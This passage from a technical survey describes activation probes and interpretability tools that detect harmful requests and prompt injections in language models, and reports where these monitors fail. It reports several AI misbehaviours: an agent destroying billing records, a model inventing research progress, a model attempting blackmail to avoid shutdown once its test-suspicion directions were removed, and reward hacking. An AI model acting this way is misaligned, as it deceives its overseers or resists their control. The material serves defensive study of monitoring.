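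| A user tells an agent to destroy billing records, describing this as routine clean-up, and the agent does it | Not obviously | Yes | Probably not | Yes |

A careful reader can fill in most of this table from the conversation, but not the knowledge column, which concerns the model's computation. A model can give the same refusal to explain how to make a weapon whether it has started to recall the method or has only recognised the request as forbidden.

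The clean-up case comes from a synthetic conversation that Alfano and colleagues used to test their Iris Cyber Probe. The user is supposedly shutting down a billing system and asks the agent to overwrite the system's ledger so that nobody can recover the contents. Any system administrator knows how to do this, so a detector of hazardous knowledge would find little. A topic detector would probably miss it too, because the message reads like a maintenance request.

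A genuine administrator might send almost the same message. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, writes the correct label for a request as

*H* = *h*(*T*, *I*, *C*)

where *T* is the text, *I* the intent and *C* the context, which includes the user's role, the target and whether anyone has authorised the work. A probe has access only to the parts of *I* and *C* that show up in the conversation. It can't check whether a user who claims to be authorised is telling the truth.

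### Probes that mostly detect the topic

Schwarz tested whether a probe trained on obviously harmful and obviously harmless requests can tell harmful requests from harmless ones on the same topic. For each of five open-weight models, he averaged the model's activations on 100 harmful requests and, separately, on 100 everyday instructions, and used the direction between the two averages as the probe. He set the threshold to catch about 95% of another 100 harmful requests.

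The probes then reached AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on a conventional test. The harmless half of this test was XSTest, a public collection of safe prompts that sound dangerous, so these scores might seem to rule out simple topic detection.

The harder test had 70 pairs of requests. Both requests in a pair had the same topic and similar wording, but one asked for a harmful action, such as deploying malware, and the other for legitimate work, such as analysing malware after an attack. The AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. At the original thresholds, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones, including 69 of 70 for the Llama 3.1 8B probe.

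The probes had some sensitivity to intent, since the harmful request scored above its partner in roughly 83% to 93% of pairs. But an operator needs one threshold for all topics. Suppose a request to deploy malware scores 9 and a request to analyse it scores 8, while a request for a phishing email scores 5 and a request for a phishing-awareness exercise scores 4. The harmful request scores higher in both pairs, but any threshold low enough to catch the phishing request also blocks the request to analyse malware. When Schwarz chose new thresholds using the matched pairs, the average of the two error rates was still 23% to 33%.

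The problem seems to come mainly from the training data. Harmful requests and everyday instructions differ in topic as well as intent, so a probe can separate them by topic alone. Training on matched pairs instead recovered the distinction in all three models where Schwarz tried it, so the activations did contain the necessary information. Simple classifiers based on the words of the request also lost accuracy on the pairs, so the problem isn't limited to probes.

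These probes were very simple, each trained on only 200 examples, and developers' own probes should do better. But *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a similar weakness in other probes for harmful requests. On an independent set of prompts, those probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. A threshold set on one dataset also did not carry over to another.

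### Hard negatives for Gemini

The obvious remedy is to train on harmless requests that resemble attacks, known as hard negatives. Kramár and colleagues used two kinds for Gemini's cyber probes.

Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled the short examples. These include a question about how attackers exploited a flaw in the Apache Struts software in the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, requests to review code for vulnerabilities, and questions from learners on security training platforms. The longer examples are synthetic multi-turn conversations that imitate attacks in which the malicious purpose emerges only gradually, but they never become malicious.

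Even after this training, the probes raised far more false alarms on security questions than on ordinary prompts:

| Probe | Ordinary short prompts | Short hard negatives | Multi-turn hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum of rolling means with attention (selected) | 0.7% | 6.71% | 11.48% |
| Design found by AlphaEvolve | 0.1% | 5.37% | 6.56% |
| Linear, mean pooling | 1.05% | 11.41% | 8.20% |
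| Linear, exponential moving average | 1.01% | 16.78% | 75.41% |

The percentages fit test sets of 149 short prompts and 61 conversations, so the selected probe probably raised 10 and 7 false alarms, respectively. The difference is partly deliberate, because Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on hard negatives much less than those on ordinary traffic. A security professional who uses the model all day would still notice it.

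The moving-average probe in the last row seems strong until it is tested on hard negatives. It missed only 5.41% of multi-turn attacks, compared with 26.25% for the selected probe. But it also flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations, so it was mostly reacting to sustained talk about security.

All these probes run only on the prompt, before Gemini responds, so they can't distinguish a harmful request that it refuses from one that it answers.

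### What one label covers

A probe learns to predict its labels, so the labelling scheme largely determines which of the four things it tracks. Suppose a user makes a harmful request, the model refuses, and the user then asks for a soup recipe:

| What one label covers | Labels for this conversation | What the probe learns to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Sensitive | That the text is about weapons |
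| Whole conversation | Harmful | That something harmful occurred somewhere |
| One exchange of request and answer | First exchange harmful or harmless, depending on the policy; second harmless | Harmful requests or harmful answers, depending on the policy |
| One chunk | Request harmful; refusal and recipe harmless | Which part is harmful |

If all of a developer's harmful examples are about weapons and all the harmless ones are about cooking, the labels effectively mark topic, though few developers intend this.

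What a probe detects can depend on how its dataset labels refusals. *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) describes a probe meant to measure how harmful an input is. The 3,780 harmful examples were harmful questions with helpful answers, while the 5,017 harmless examples included harmful questions that a model had refused. Since the question alone can't determine the label, the probe has to use something about the answer. It classified 91.12% of test examples correctly, which is better evidence that it recognised harmful assistance than that it recognised harmful intent. The helpful answers came from a model altered to stop refusing, so differences in writing style may have made the task easier.

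Even when a probe is trained on labels for the request, it can end up tracking the model's reaction to it. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares probes at the last token of the request with probes at the last formatting token before the answer. Researchers fine-tuned models on harmless data, and some of the models then refused less. At the end of the request, the probe trained before fine-tuning still separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before. At the later position, in the models that refused less, the original probe kept only 38% of its separation, while a new probe trained on each fine-tuned model kept 67%.

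The later activation therefore seems to partly reflect whether the model is about to refuse. A probe on this activation could lose accuracy after harmless fine-tuning, even though the model still represents the request as harmful. The size of the effect is less certain, because some of the original separation came from differences between the datasets the requests came from.

None of these schemes labels hazardous knowledge. Most published probes are trained on labels for intent or assistance, so a high score doesn't show that the model is using knowledge an attacker would need. For example, a model trained on only school-level chemistry can still recognise a request for a chemical weapon. A probe trained to detect such requests could give a high score both to this model and to one that has learned how to make a nerve agent.

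He and colleagues provide some evidence that their probe depends on the meaning the model recovers from text. When they encoded text with ciphers that Llama 3.1 couldn't read, the probe's AUROC fell to about 0.60. After they fine-tuned the model to read the ciphers, the same probe reached about 0.99 without retraining. But a model can understand a request without recalling how to fulfil it. Detecting whether it has recalled that knowledge requires other methods, such as looking for features of biological concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate components.

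### Segment-level coherence

In April 2026, He and colleagues tried to reduce the false alarms that technical terms cause in harmless biology and chemistry. They kept one label per exchange but changed the loss. The new loss used the eight highest-scoring windows instead of softmax weights and penalised uneven scores in harmless exchanges.

Suppose a harmful exchange has 100 windows, of which one contains a technical term and scores +6 while the rest score −4. (Real windows overlap, so their scores would change more gradually.) With softmax weights, the loss is only 0.02. Further evidence could barely reduce it, so the probe can learn to rely on the term. Averaging the eight highest scores instead gives (6 − 7 × 4) / 8 = −2.75 and a loss of 2.81, so training pushes the probe to find evidence in more of the exchange.

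For a harmless exchange with the same scores, the new loss is actually more lenient. Softmax weights give a loss of 5.98, which strongly discourages the isolated high score, whereas the average of eight windows gives only 0.06. The penalty partly makes up for this. It gives each window score *u*ₜ the weight

*p*ₜ = 1 / (1 + exp(−*u*ₜ/2))

and then calculates the weighted variance of the scores:

*V* = Σₜ *p*ₜ(*u*ₜ − *μ*)² / Σₜ *p*ₜ

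Here *μ* is the weighted mean of the scores. High-scoring windows have weights near 1 and low-scoring ones have small weights, so a few high scores among many low ones produce a large variance. The loss for a harmless exchange includes 0.01 × *V*. In the example, *V* is about 6.9, so this term adds 0.07 to the loss of 0.06.

The leniency matters less once the probe is in use, because an exponential moving average smooths the window scores again, giving the newest score a weight of 10%. For example, one window scoring +6 raises a running score of −4 only to −3.

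He and colleagues measured performance with a version of AUROC that covers false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale. It is roughly the average recall over that range, and random guessing scores about 2%. One of their two biology test sets contains attacks and ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which are mostly about other subjects. The other consists entirely of biology conversations, some of which violate Anthropic's policy.

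| Model | Attacks against ordinary chat | Biology conversations only | Best earlier probe, biology only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.00% | 68.29% | 53.53% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.07% | 66.88% | about 53.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 95.24% | 73.99% | 73.14% |

The new probe clearly improves on earlier ones for Llama and Qwen when both classes are about biology, but hardly at all for Gemma. Its scores are also 21 to 28 points lower on this test than against ordinary chat. Most of its apparent accuracy against ordinary chat therefore can't be taken as evidence that it recognises intent. The drop was even larger for a version of the design selected for Gemini's cyber probes, which on Llama scored 93.41% against ordinary chat and 19.58% on biology conversations.

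For chemistry, He and colleagues generated training questions in matched versions, one asking for prohibited information and the other a legitimate question on a related subject. They tested the probe on attacks from a red-teaming exercise, in which testers had tried to get help with chemical weapons, and compared these with several collections of harmless text. The results for Llama were:

| Harmless text | Softmax weights | New loss |
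|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in science (MMLU) | 99.84% | 99.87% |
| Chemistry collection (ChemPile) | 95.44% | 94.45% |
| Ordinary chat on other subjects | 83.72% | 87.63% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 75.73% | 81.19% |
| Chemistry reasoning problems (Ether0) | 77.85% | 78.30% |
| Ordinary chat about chemistry | 63.88% | 68.00% |
| Molecule generation tasks (50 examples) | 56.09% | 62.33% |

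The new loss helped in six of the seven comparisons. The average gain over all seven collections was 2.8 percentage points for both Llama and Qwen3 and 1.7 for Gemma 2. Applying the penalty to harmful exchanges as well removed its benefit, which supports excluding them.

Topic doesn't fully explain the results in this table. The probe separated attacks from science exams almost perfectly, but was less accurate at separating them from ordinary chat about unrelated subjects. Exam questions are probably easy to distinguish from attacks, even when they are full of chemistry, because they look unlike what users type to a chatbot. Chemistry questions asked in a chat, which are the realistic comparison, were among the hardest to distinguish from attacks.

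### The Iris Cyber Probe

A different approach is to label exactly where the harm occurs. Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI did this for the Iris Cyber Probe, published in November 2026. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and monitors Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model.

For every token, the probe reads the activation of 5,120 numbers that enters the 27th layer of Beam. It normalises this activation and reduces it to 64 numbers. A recurrent network called a minGRU then updates a state of 128 numbers, which starts at zero for each conversation. For each number in the state, the update is

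new value = (1 − *z*) × old value + *z* × candidate

where the network calculates both *z* and the candidate from the current token's 64 numbers. This resembles an exponential moving average, except that *z* changes from token to token. If *z* is near 0, the state barely changes and the network retains what it had stored. If *z* is near 1, the new information replaces it. A final logistic step turns the state into a score.

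The state lets the probe interpret a message in light of earlier ones. This helps with cases like the clean-up command, where the meaning of an innocent-looking instruction may depend on what the user said several turns before. The probe flagged the command, the agent's reasoning about it and the resulting tool call, all of which one text monitor missed.

A language model labelled the training data. It divided each conversation into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. For each chunk, it then answered a series of questions about the cyber policy, using the conversation up to that point. If it was uncertain, it followed more than one branch of the questions and labelled the chunk only if every branch gave the same result. Unlabelled chunks stayed in the conversation as context.

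A chunk can include both a harmful tool call and the reasoning that leads up to it. Flagging the reasoning leaves time to stop the call. If only the call were labeled harmful, the training loss would penalize the probe for this early warning.

The training set had 1,041,072 labelled chunks from 52,387 conversations, and about 22% of the chunks were harmful. Alfano and colleagues used softmax weights like those in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, but calculated them separately within each chunk. Performance was still improving when they reached the full training set.

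They set separate thresholds for requests and assistance, because harmless examples of the two have different ranges of scores. They first chose a threshold for each that gave the same false-positive rate on chunks, then shifted both by the same amount until at most 1% or 5% of harmless validation conversations raised any alarm. On new conversations, the results were:

| Target for harmless conversations flagged | Harmful requests caught | Harmful assistance caught | Harmless chunks flagged |
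|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71.4% | 62.3% | 1.59% |
| 5% | 94.7% | 92.4% | 10.83% |

Harmful assistance was harder to catch than harmful requests, especially at the stricter setting. The same automated process produced the training and test labels, so these rates measure agreement with that process and would not reveal mistakes shared by both sets of labels.

At a setting meant to flag 5% of harmless conversations, the probe flagged 10.83% of chunks labeled harmless. Nearly all these chunks came from conversations that contained something harmful elsewhere. The probe flagged 21.0% of the chunks labeled harmless in such conversations, compared with 0.80% in entirely harmless ones. When Alfano and colleagues inspected the flagged chunks, many seemed to be harmful after all, so some of the errors are in the labels. But the same pattern would appear if the recurrent state kept the score high after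 the harm had passed, which would make it harder for an operator to let a refusal or a harmless follow-up through.

### What chunk labels gain and lose

To isolate the effect of the labels, Alfano and colleagues trained two otherwise identical probes, one with a label for each chunk and the other with a single label for the conversation. They repeated this at three learning rates. The scores below are AUROCs restricted to false-positive rates up to 10% and rescaled so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

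| Training labels | Finding harmful requests | Finding harmful assistance | Finding conversations that contain harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunk | 0.889–0.900 | 0.843–0.863 | 0.939–0.947 |
| Whole conversation | 0.596–0.654 | 0.614–0.624 | 0.950–0.960 |

With conversation labels, the probe was slightly better at recognising that a conversation contained harm but much worse at locating the harmful part. This makes sense because a label for the whole conversation doesn't train the probe to lower its score when the model refuses or the user changes the subject. Conversation labels would suit an operator who reviews accounts later. An operator who wants to interrupt an answer needs to know which part is harmful, so chunk labels are worth the slightly lower accuracy in recognising harmful conversations.

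Even with chunk labels, the first alarm often came at the wrong moment. At the 5% setting, there were 2,828 test conversations with a harmful chunk:

| First alarm | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Before the first harmful chunk | 279 (10%) |
| During the first harmful chunk | 1,586 (56%) |
| After the first harmful chunk | 795 (28%) |
| Never | 168 (6%) |

A late alarm may still stop the most serious part of an attack, but it comes too late if the first harmful chunk was an irreversible command. Overall recall doesn't measure whether the alarm came in time, because it counts each detected harmful chunk as a success even if earlier ones were missed.

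The probe also performed worse on real use than on synthetic conversations. At the 5% setting, it detected 97.8% of harmful synthetic conversations and flagged 2.48% of harmless ones. On deployment data, it detected 92.5% of harmful conversations and flagged 6.93% of harmless ones. Training on synthetic conversations alone made the gap much larger. The restricted AUROC on chunks from deployment and outside vendors was then 0.698, compared with 0.836 for a training set of similar size that also included those sources.

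Conversation length affects detection and false alarms separately. In the synthetic conversations, the probe became worse at distinguishing harmful from harmless chunks as more text preceded them, but it still outperformed the other probes tested. Length may not be the cause, because long conversations also differ in content, and only 29 of them had at least 128,000 tokens before the chunk.

The evidence on false alarms is stronger. Alfano and colleagues ran the probe on 3,217 harmless coding sessions with real users, the longest 1.02 million tokens. At the 5% setting, it flagged about 18 of them (0.56%). This rate is far below the 5% target because the validation conversations used to set the threshold were deliberately difficult, while most coding sessions have little to do with security.

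## Reading a model's concepts and testing whether it uses them

When a probe raises an alarm, an analyst can't tell from its score or its thousands of weights what it reacted to. A high AUROC also doesn't show that the model itself uses the information the probe detects. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour, have developed methods to find out what an internal signal means and whether the model's behaviour depends on it.

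### Decodable information and used information

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". When they asked which language the passage was in, Claude answered French. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked Claude to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A probe could read the language from this representation in all three tasks, but only the first two depend on it.

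The usual tests of dependence are ablation, which removes a direction from the activations, and steering, which adds more of it. For an activation *h* and a direction *d* of length 1, they are

ablation: *h* − (*d* · *h*)*d*

steering: *h* + *αd*

where *α* sets the strength. If *h* is (3, 4) and *d* is (1, 0), ablation gives (0, 4), and steering with *α* = 2 gives (5, 4).

If ablating a direction changes the model's behaviour, something along that direction mattered. If nothing changes, the model may not use the information, or it may hold another copy elsewhere. Steering shows that a direction can influence behaviour, but a large *α* can create activations that never occur in normal use. Either edit can also damage the model in ways unrelated to the concept, so a good experiment includes edits of the same size in random directions for comparison.

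### Sparse autoencoders as detectors

An ablation is hard to interpret if nobody knows what the direction represents. A sparse autoencoder is a network that looks for meaningful directions without labels, by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few active features out of a very large set. For an activation *x*, it computes the strength of each feature,

*f*ᵢ = max(0, *e*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

and rebuilds the activation from the features' directions *d*ᵢ:

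*x̂* = *c* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Training adjusts *e*, *b*, *c* and *d* to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σᵢ *f*ᵢ

The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises active features. If *λ* is 0.2, three features with a strength of 2 each might rebuild an activation perfectly, for a loss of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. A single feature with a strength of 4 might leave a squared error of 0.3, for a loss of 0.3 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.1. The second loss is lower, so training would lead to the single feature.

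Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. To find out what a feature represents, researchers usually read the texts in which it is most active.

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, 2024) tested whether dictionary learning features make better inputs for a detector than raw activations. They trained logistic regressions to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons, using the middle layers of an 18-layer model and of Claude 3 Sonnet. The training prompts were synthetic, and the researchers call their results preliminary.

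Features did as well as raw activations on the synthetic test sets, or slightly better, when each feature was represented by its highest value anywhere in the prompt. On another set, labelled "human", raw activations from Sonnet did slightly better. The features' clearest advantage was on prompts translated into other languages or written in encodings such as base64, where their AUROC was 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. This result, from only one dataset, suggests that features depend less than raw activations on the form of the text.

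The part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct also contained useful information. A classifier trained only on this remainder did about as well as one trained on the features. Bricken and colleagues suspect that the sparsity penalty is the cause. If a feature's true strength is *a*, the loss (*a* − *f*)² + *λf* is lowest at *f* = *a* − *λ*/2, so the autoencoder underestimates every active feature and some of its signal stays in the remainder.

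The features' main benefit was that people could read them. One feature that pushed the classifier strongly towards "harmless" responded to an aspect of presentation unrelated to harm. That aspect had appeared mostly in harmless synthetic prompts, so the classifier had learned to rely on it. Further tests showed that the same flaw made both classifiers easy to mislead, although it was not visible in the weights of the one trained on raw activations. Bricken and colleagues still call raw activations a strong baseline and say they may be preferable where accuracy matters most.

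### BioRefusalAudit

In *BioRefusalAudit*, DeLeeuw (2026) used features to study refusals instead of requests. The idea is that a refusal may be shallow, with features for hazardous content still active while the model declines, and that such a refusal may fail when the wording changes. DeLeeuw, an independent researcher, built the audit over a hackathon weekend.

Automated judges first score the model's response on five labels: refuse, comply, partly comply, hedge and evade. These scores form a vector *s*. The features provide a second vector *f*, with scores for biological content, hazard vocabulary, refusal, hedging and signs of deception. A matrix *T* converts the labels into the internal scores that would be expected, and the divergence is

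*D* = 1 − cos(*f*, *T*ᵀ*s*)

Suppose a sound refusal should activate only refusal features. If the refusal features have a strength of 0.8, the hazard features 0.6 and the rest zero, the cosine is 0.8 and *D* is 0.2. If those two strengths are swapped, the cosine is 0.6 and *D* is 0.4.

DeLeeuw gave 75 prompts to five small open-weight models. Four of them have separate figures for ordinary biology and for prompts close to a hazard:

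| Model | Ordinary biology refused | Hazard-adjacent prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 30% | 91% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 83% | 95% |
| Phi-3-mini | 87% | 95% |

The fifth, Gemma 4 E2B, refused 65 of the 75 prompts in its standard chat format and none without it. Only Llama distinguished the two kinds of prompt reasonably well. Gemma 2 hedged on all the hazard-adjacent prompts, partly because they were vaguely worded. It refused 67 of 100 more explicitly worded prompts that another language model had generated.

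These results come from the models' answers alone. The feature analysis covers only the two Gemma models. In 39 of Gemma 2's 67 refusals, hazard features stayed active, which the audit counts as a sign that the refusal is shallow. But a model has to represent a hazard to recognise and refuse it, so active hazard features don't show that a refusal is shallow. The refusal features are also doubtful, since they were active on 82 of 100 ordinary biology prompts while the model was complying. DeLeeuw selected features by statistical differences between groups of prompts, and many of the selected features responded to general technical or governance vocabulary.

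The most striking result is on Gemma 4, where *D* averaged 0.896 when the model complied and 0.249 when it refused, with no overlap. However, the formula for *D* includes the compliance or refusal label, so *D* would take a different value for each even if *f* were identical for every prompt. The standard deviations within the two groups were only 0.001 and 0.004, so *f* may have been nearly identical across prompts, and the gap may reveal very little about the model's internal state.

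Another weakness is that the result depends on the prompts used to calibrate the matrix *T*. When DeLeeuw calibrated it on differently phrased prompts, he found more divergence for ordinary biology than for hazardous biology, the reverse of the original result. *BioRefusalAudit* addresses a useful question about refusals, but *D* isn't yet a reliable way to answer it.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens translates an activation directly into words, so nobody has to interpret features one by one. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed it at Anthropic. For each layer, they measured how a small change in an activation would change the final-layer activations at the same token and at later ones. They averaged this over many tokens in 1,000 ordinary prompts:

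*J* = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*(layer)

*J* is a matrix that converts an activation from the middle of the model into an approximate final-layer activation. The model's last step then turns the result into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. Averaging over many prompts helps separate this general tendency from what any single prompt requires.

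The lens has an advantage over a probe because its directions come from measured effects on the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues also tested these directions by intervening on them. Given a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Claude answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, Claude answered 6.

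Another experiment shows how much decodable information a model can leave unused. Gurnee and colleagues split Claude's representation of a concept into a part made from 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. They then asked Claude to think of something, such as a sport, and tried to change its choice by swapping either part, with edits of equal size. Swapping the lens part moved the new concept into Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. A probe trained on the whole activation can rely on the remainder, even though it has little influence on this task.

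The lens also provided the best-known example of a model recognising an injection without saying so. During a test, Claude Opus 4.5 chose to search for recent interpretability research and received fabricated results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. Claude ignored them in its reply and made up research progress instead. As Claude processed the fabricated text, the lens showed the words "fake", "injection", "false", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison".

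Gurnee and colleagues conclude that Claude had identified an injection and left the results out for that reason. The words support the conclusion that Claude had identified an injection, though the case study describes false claims and mentions no planted instruction, so it may not be an injection in the narrower sense. Showing that Claude left the results out for that reason would need an ablation, which the case study doesn't include.

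The researchers did test the effect of removing directions in a different scenario, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". Claude attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs with the directions for these words intact, and in 13 with them removed. Suspicion that the scenario was a test therefore seems to have contributed to Claude's good behaviour, although it still declined in most runs after the directions were removed.

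The lens has had mixed results as a detector. In October 2026, Gupta and Tembey compared five internal methods, and the lens had an overall AUROC of 0.811 on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 0.711 on Gemma-4-26B. It ranked second on Qwen, behind the exposure probe at 0.836, and third on Gemma. Its weakest result was 0.519, on successful attacks against Gemma.

Even these scores depended on a trained classifier. Gupta and Tembey recorded how highly the lens ranked the six words from the Claude example and a longer list of related terms, then fitted a logistic regression to those rankings on 680 pairs of clean and injected prompts.

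The weak performance has several possible causes. The lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it can show "prompt injection" only as two separate words. A fixed list of terms may also miss the words that a particular model associates with an attack. And if a model follows an injection without recognising it, there may be no suspicious concept for the lens to find. Gurnee and colleagues add that well-practised behaviour can bypass these representations, as it did when the model continued the Spanish passage.

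### Natural language autoencoders

A list of single words can't show how concepts relate. It might include "user", "attacker" and "request" without showing who asked for what. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that produces several paragraphs of prose instead.

The method uses two modified copies of the language model. One receives an activation *h* and writes an explanation *z*. The other receives only the explanation and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards the pair for reducing

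‖*h* − reconstruction(*z*)‖²

This works on the same principle as a sparse autoencoder, but with text instead of a list of features. The trained versions recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations. However, the training objective doesn't require the explanation to be true or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first trained the explaining model on summaries written by Claude, and penalized it for drifting from ordinary language.

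Explanations often contain invented details. For example, one explanation for a passage about Korean historical records mentioned a specific chronicle that wasn't in the passage. General themes were more reliable than specific details, as were claims that recurred in the explanations of several nearby tokens. An analyst can check claims about the input against the original text, but can't check claims about what the model suspects that way.

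Editing an explanation can test whether the concepts in it affect the model's output. In one experiment, the user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system message indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. Claude nearly always gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the explanation so that even numbers brought a penalty, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. Claude then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with random edits. A similar test on a planned rhyme succeeded only about half the time.

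So far, researchers have used the method mainly in audits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked automated agents to find the hidden objective of a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward system. Agents with natural language explanations could identify the objective without access to the training data, but sparse autoencoder features did not reliably help. The features revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

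### Asking the model about a probe's signal

Dong and colleagues tried to explain their exposure probes by comparing their scores with the model's own answers to questions. At each point where a probe gave a score, they inserted a short question at the start of the model's reasoning. The question was phrased as if the model were asking itself, and had two options, A and B. One question was whether a risk of prompt injection was present. They read the model's probabilities for the two options without having it generate an answer. Because models can favour the first option regardless of content, they asked each question twice with the options swapped and averaged the results.

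They did this for 128 candidate explanations, including 32 unrelated ones as controls. Each explanation received a score

*B* = √(*αγ*)

where *α* is the size of the rank correlation between the model's answers and the probe's scores. The other factor, *γ*, measures how well the answers alone predict exposure. It is 2 × (AUROC − 0.5), or zero if the AUROC is below chance. If the correlation is 0.5 and the answers have an AUROC of 0.9, then *γ* is 0.8 and *B* is about 0.63.

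The best explanations varied among the eight models. Five of them are:

| Model | Best explanation | Its score | "Prompt-injection risk is present" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | A tool output tells the model how to respond | 0.613 | 4th, 0.571 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | The input tries to extract the prompt | 0.591 | 19th, 0.464 |
| GPT-oss-20B | A tool result seems to contain malicious instructions | 0.482 | 3rd, 0.405 |
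| Gemma-4-31B | Injected instructions may be influencing the planned response | 0.668 | 87th, 0.464 |
| Kimi-K3 | The model may be about to follow the input instead of the user's task | 0.706 | 4th, 0.673 |

The general statement that an injection risk is present did not come first for any of the eight. Dong and colleagues conclude that the probes' signals contain more than the exposure label, and that the cues supporting the same detection task differ between models.

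Dong and colleagues also noticed that the best explanations for Gemma-4-31B, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.2 all concern the response the model is planning. Attacks on these three models succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, compared with 13.6% for the other five. The researchers suggest that a model resists injections better when it connects the signal to its next action. This is plausible, but the evidence is a comparison of only eight models, which differ in many other ways.

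The choice of layer may also explain some of the variation. Kimi-K3's probe read the 92nd of 93 layers, while the probe for Qwen3.5-9B read the 2nd of 32, where the model has done little processing, so its signal is more likely to concern the input than a planned response. The ranks also exaggerate the differences, because many of the candidates are close in meaning and small differences in score can produce large differences in rank. In Gemma, the general statement ranked 87th but scored 0.464, higher than the best explanation for Qwen3.5-2B, at 0.433.

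If the probe and the model's answer are both accurate, they will correlate even if they depend on different information, because both follow the exposure label. Measuring the correlation separately among exposed and unexposed cases would be more informative. The question may also lead the model to infer something it hadn't inferred before being asked. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this objection to follow-up questions in general, and add that the model may not answer honestly.

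Sometimes the answers miss information that the activations contain. For Qwen3.5-2B, answers to the best question predicted exposure with an AUROC of 0.753, while the probe reached 0.979. An operator who relied on the small model's answers would lose nearly half of the probe's advantage over chance.

### Explanations after an alarm

The amount of computation these methods need also limits their use as alarms. A linear probe needs about 8,000 operations to read an activation of 4,096 numbers. Computing every feature of a million-feature autoencoder takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly as many as running a separate model with 4 billion parameters. A classifier that needs only 100 of the features could compute just those in about 800,000 operations, but the analyst would then see only features chosen in advance. A natural language explanation takes far more computation, because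 a model as large as the one under study may have to write several hundred tokens to explain a single activation.

An operator who runs a probe on every token can reserve such explanations for the few cases the probe flags. In those cases, a readable feature or a recurring theme can suggest a cause that nobody had thought to label. An analyst can then test that cause by ablation, or by changing the suspected cue in the text and rerunning the probe. Before deployment, the same checks can show that a probe relies on the wrong cue, as they did for the biology classifiers.

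## Whether a probe detects the injection or something that accompanies it

A probe that relies on the wrong cue can still score well on held-out examples if those examples contain the same cue. This is a serious problem for prompt injection, where the usual argument for a probe goes like this:

1. The probe separates attacked cases from clean ones that were absent from its training data.
2. The attacked and clean cases differ only in the injection.
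3. So the probe detects the injection.
4. So it will detect injections in use.

There is plenty of evidence that probes can separate text with injections from text without them, but the injection is usually not the only difference between the two. An injection also makes a text longer, often comes in distinctive formatting, and reaches an agent at a particular stage of its task. If one of these cues separates the training examples as well as the injection does, nothing in the training favors a classifier that detects the injection over one that detects the cue. Expecting a probe to work in use also assumes that the text it is applied to resembles the text in the test.

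### Leaving out a whole dataset

Held-out examples usually come from the same datasets as the training examples. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this inflates a probe's test scores, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. The prompts included injections, jailbreaks, harmful requests and ordinary text such as business email. Standard cross-validation splits all the prompts at random into five parts and tests each part with a probe trained on the other four. Leave-one-dataset-out testing holds out a whole dataset instead.

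For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets left out. Across four models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, leaving out whole datasets lowered the AUROC by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

The results for individual datasets varied much more. On a collection of attempts to extract a password, the Llama probe was 99.5% accurate when its training data included other examples from the collection and 79.4% accurate when it didn't. On another dataset, accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. When Fomin left the Enron emails, which are all harmless, out of the training data, the probe flagged 17% of them. Results also differed between models. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of poisoned tool results, while the probe for Qwen3.5-2B caught none.

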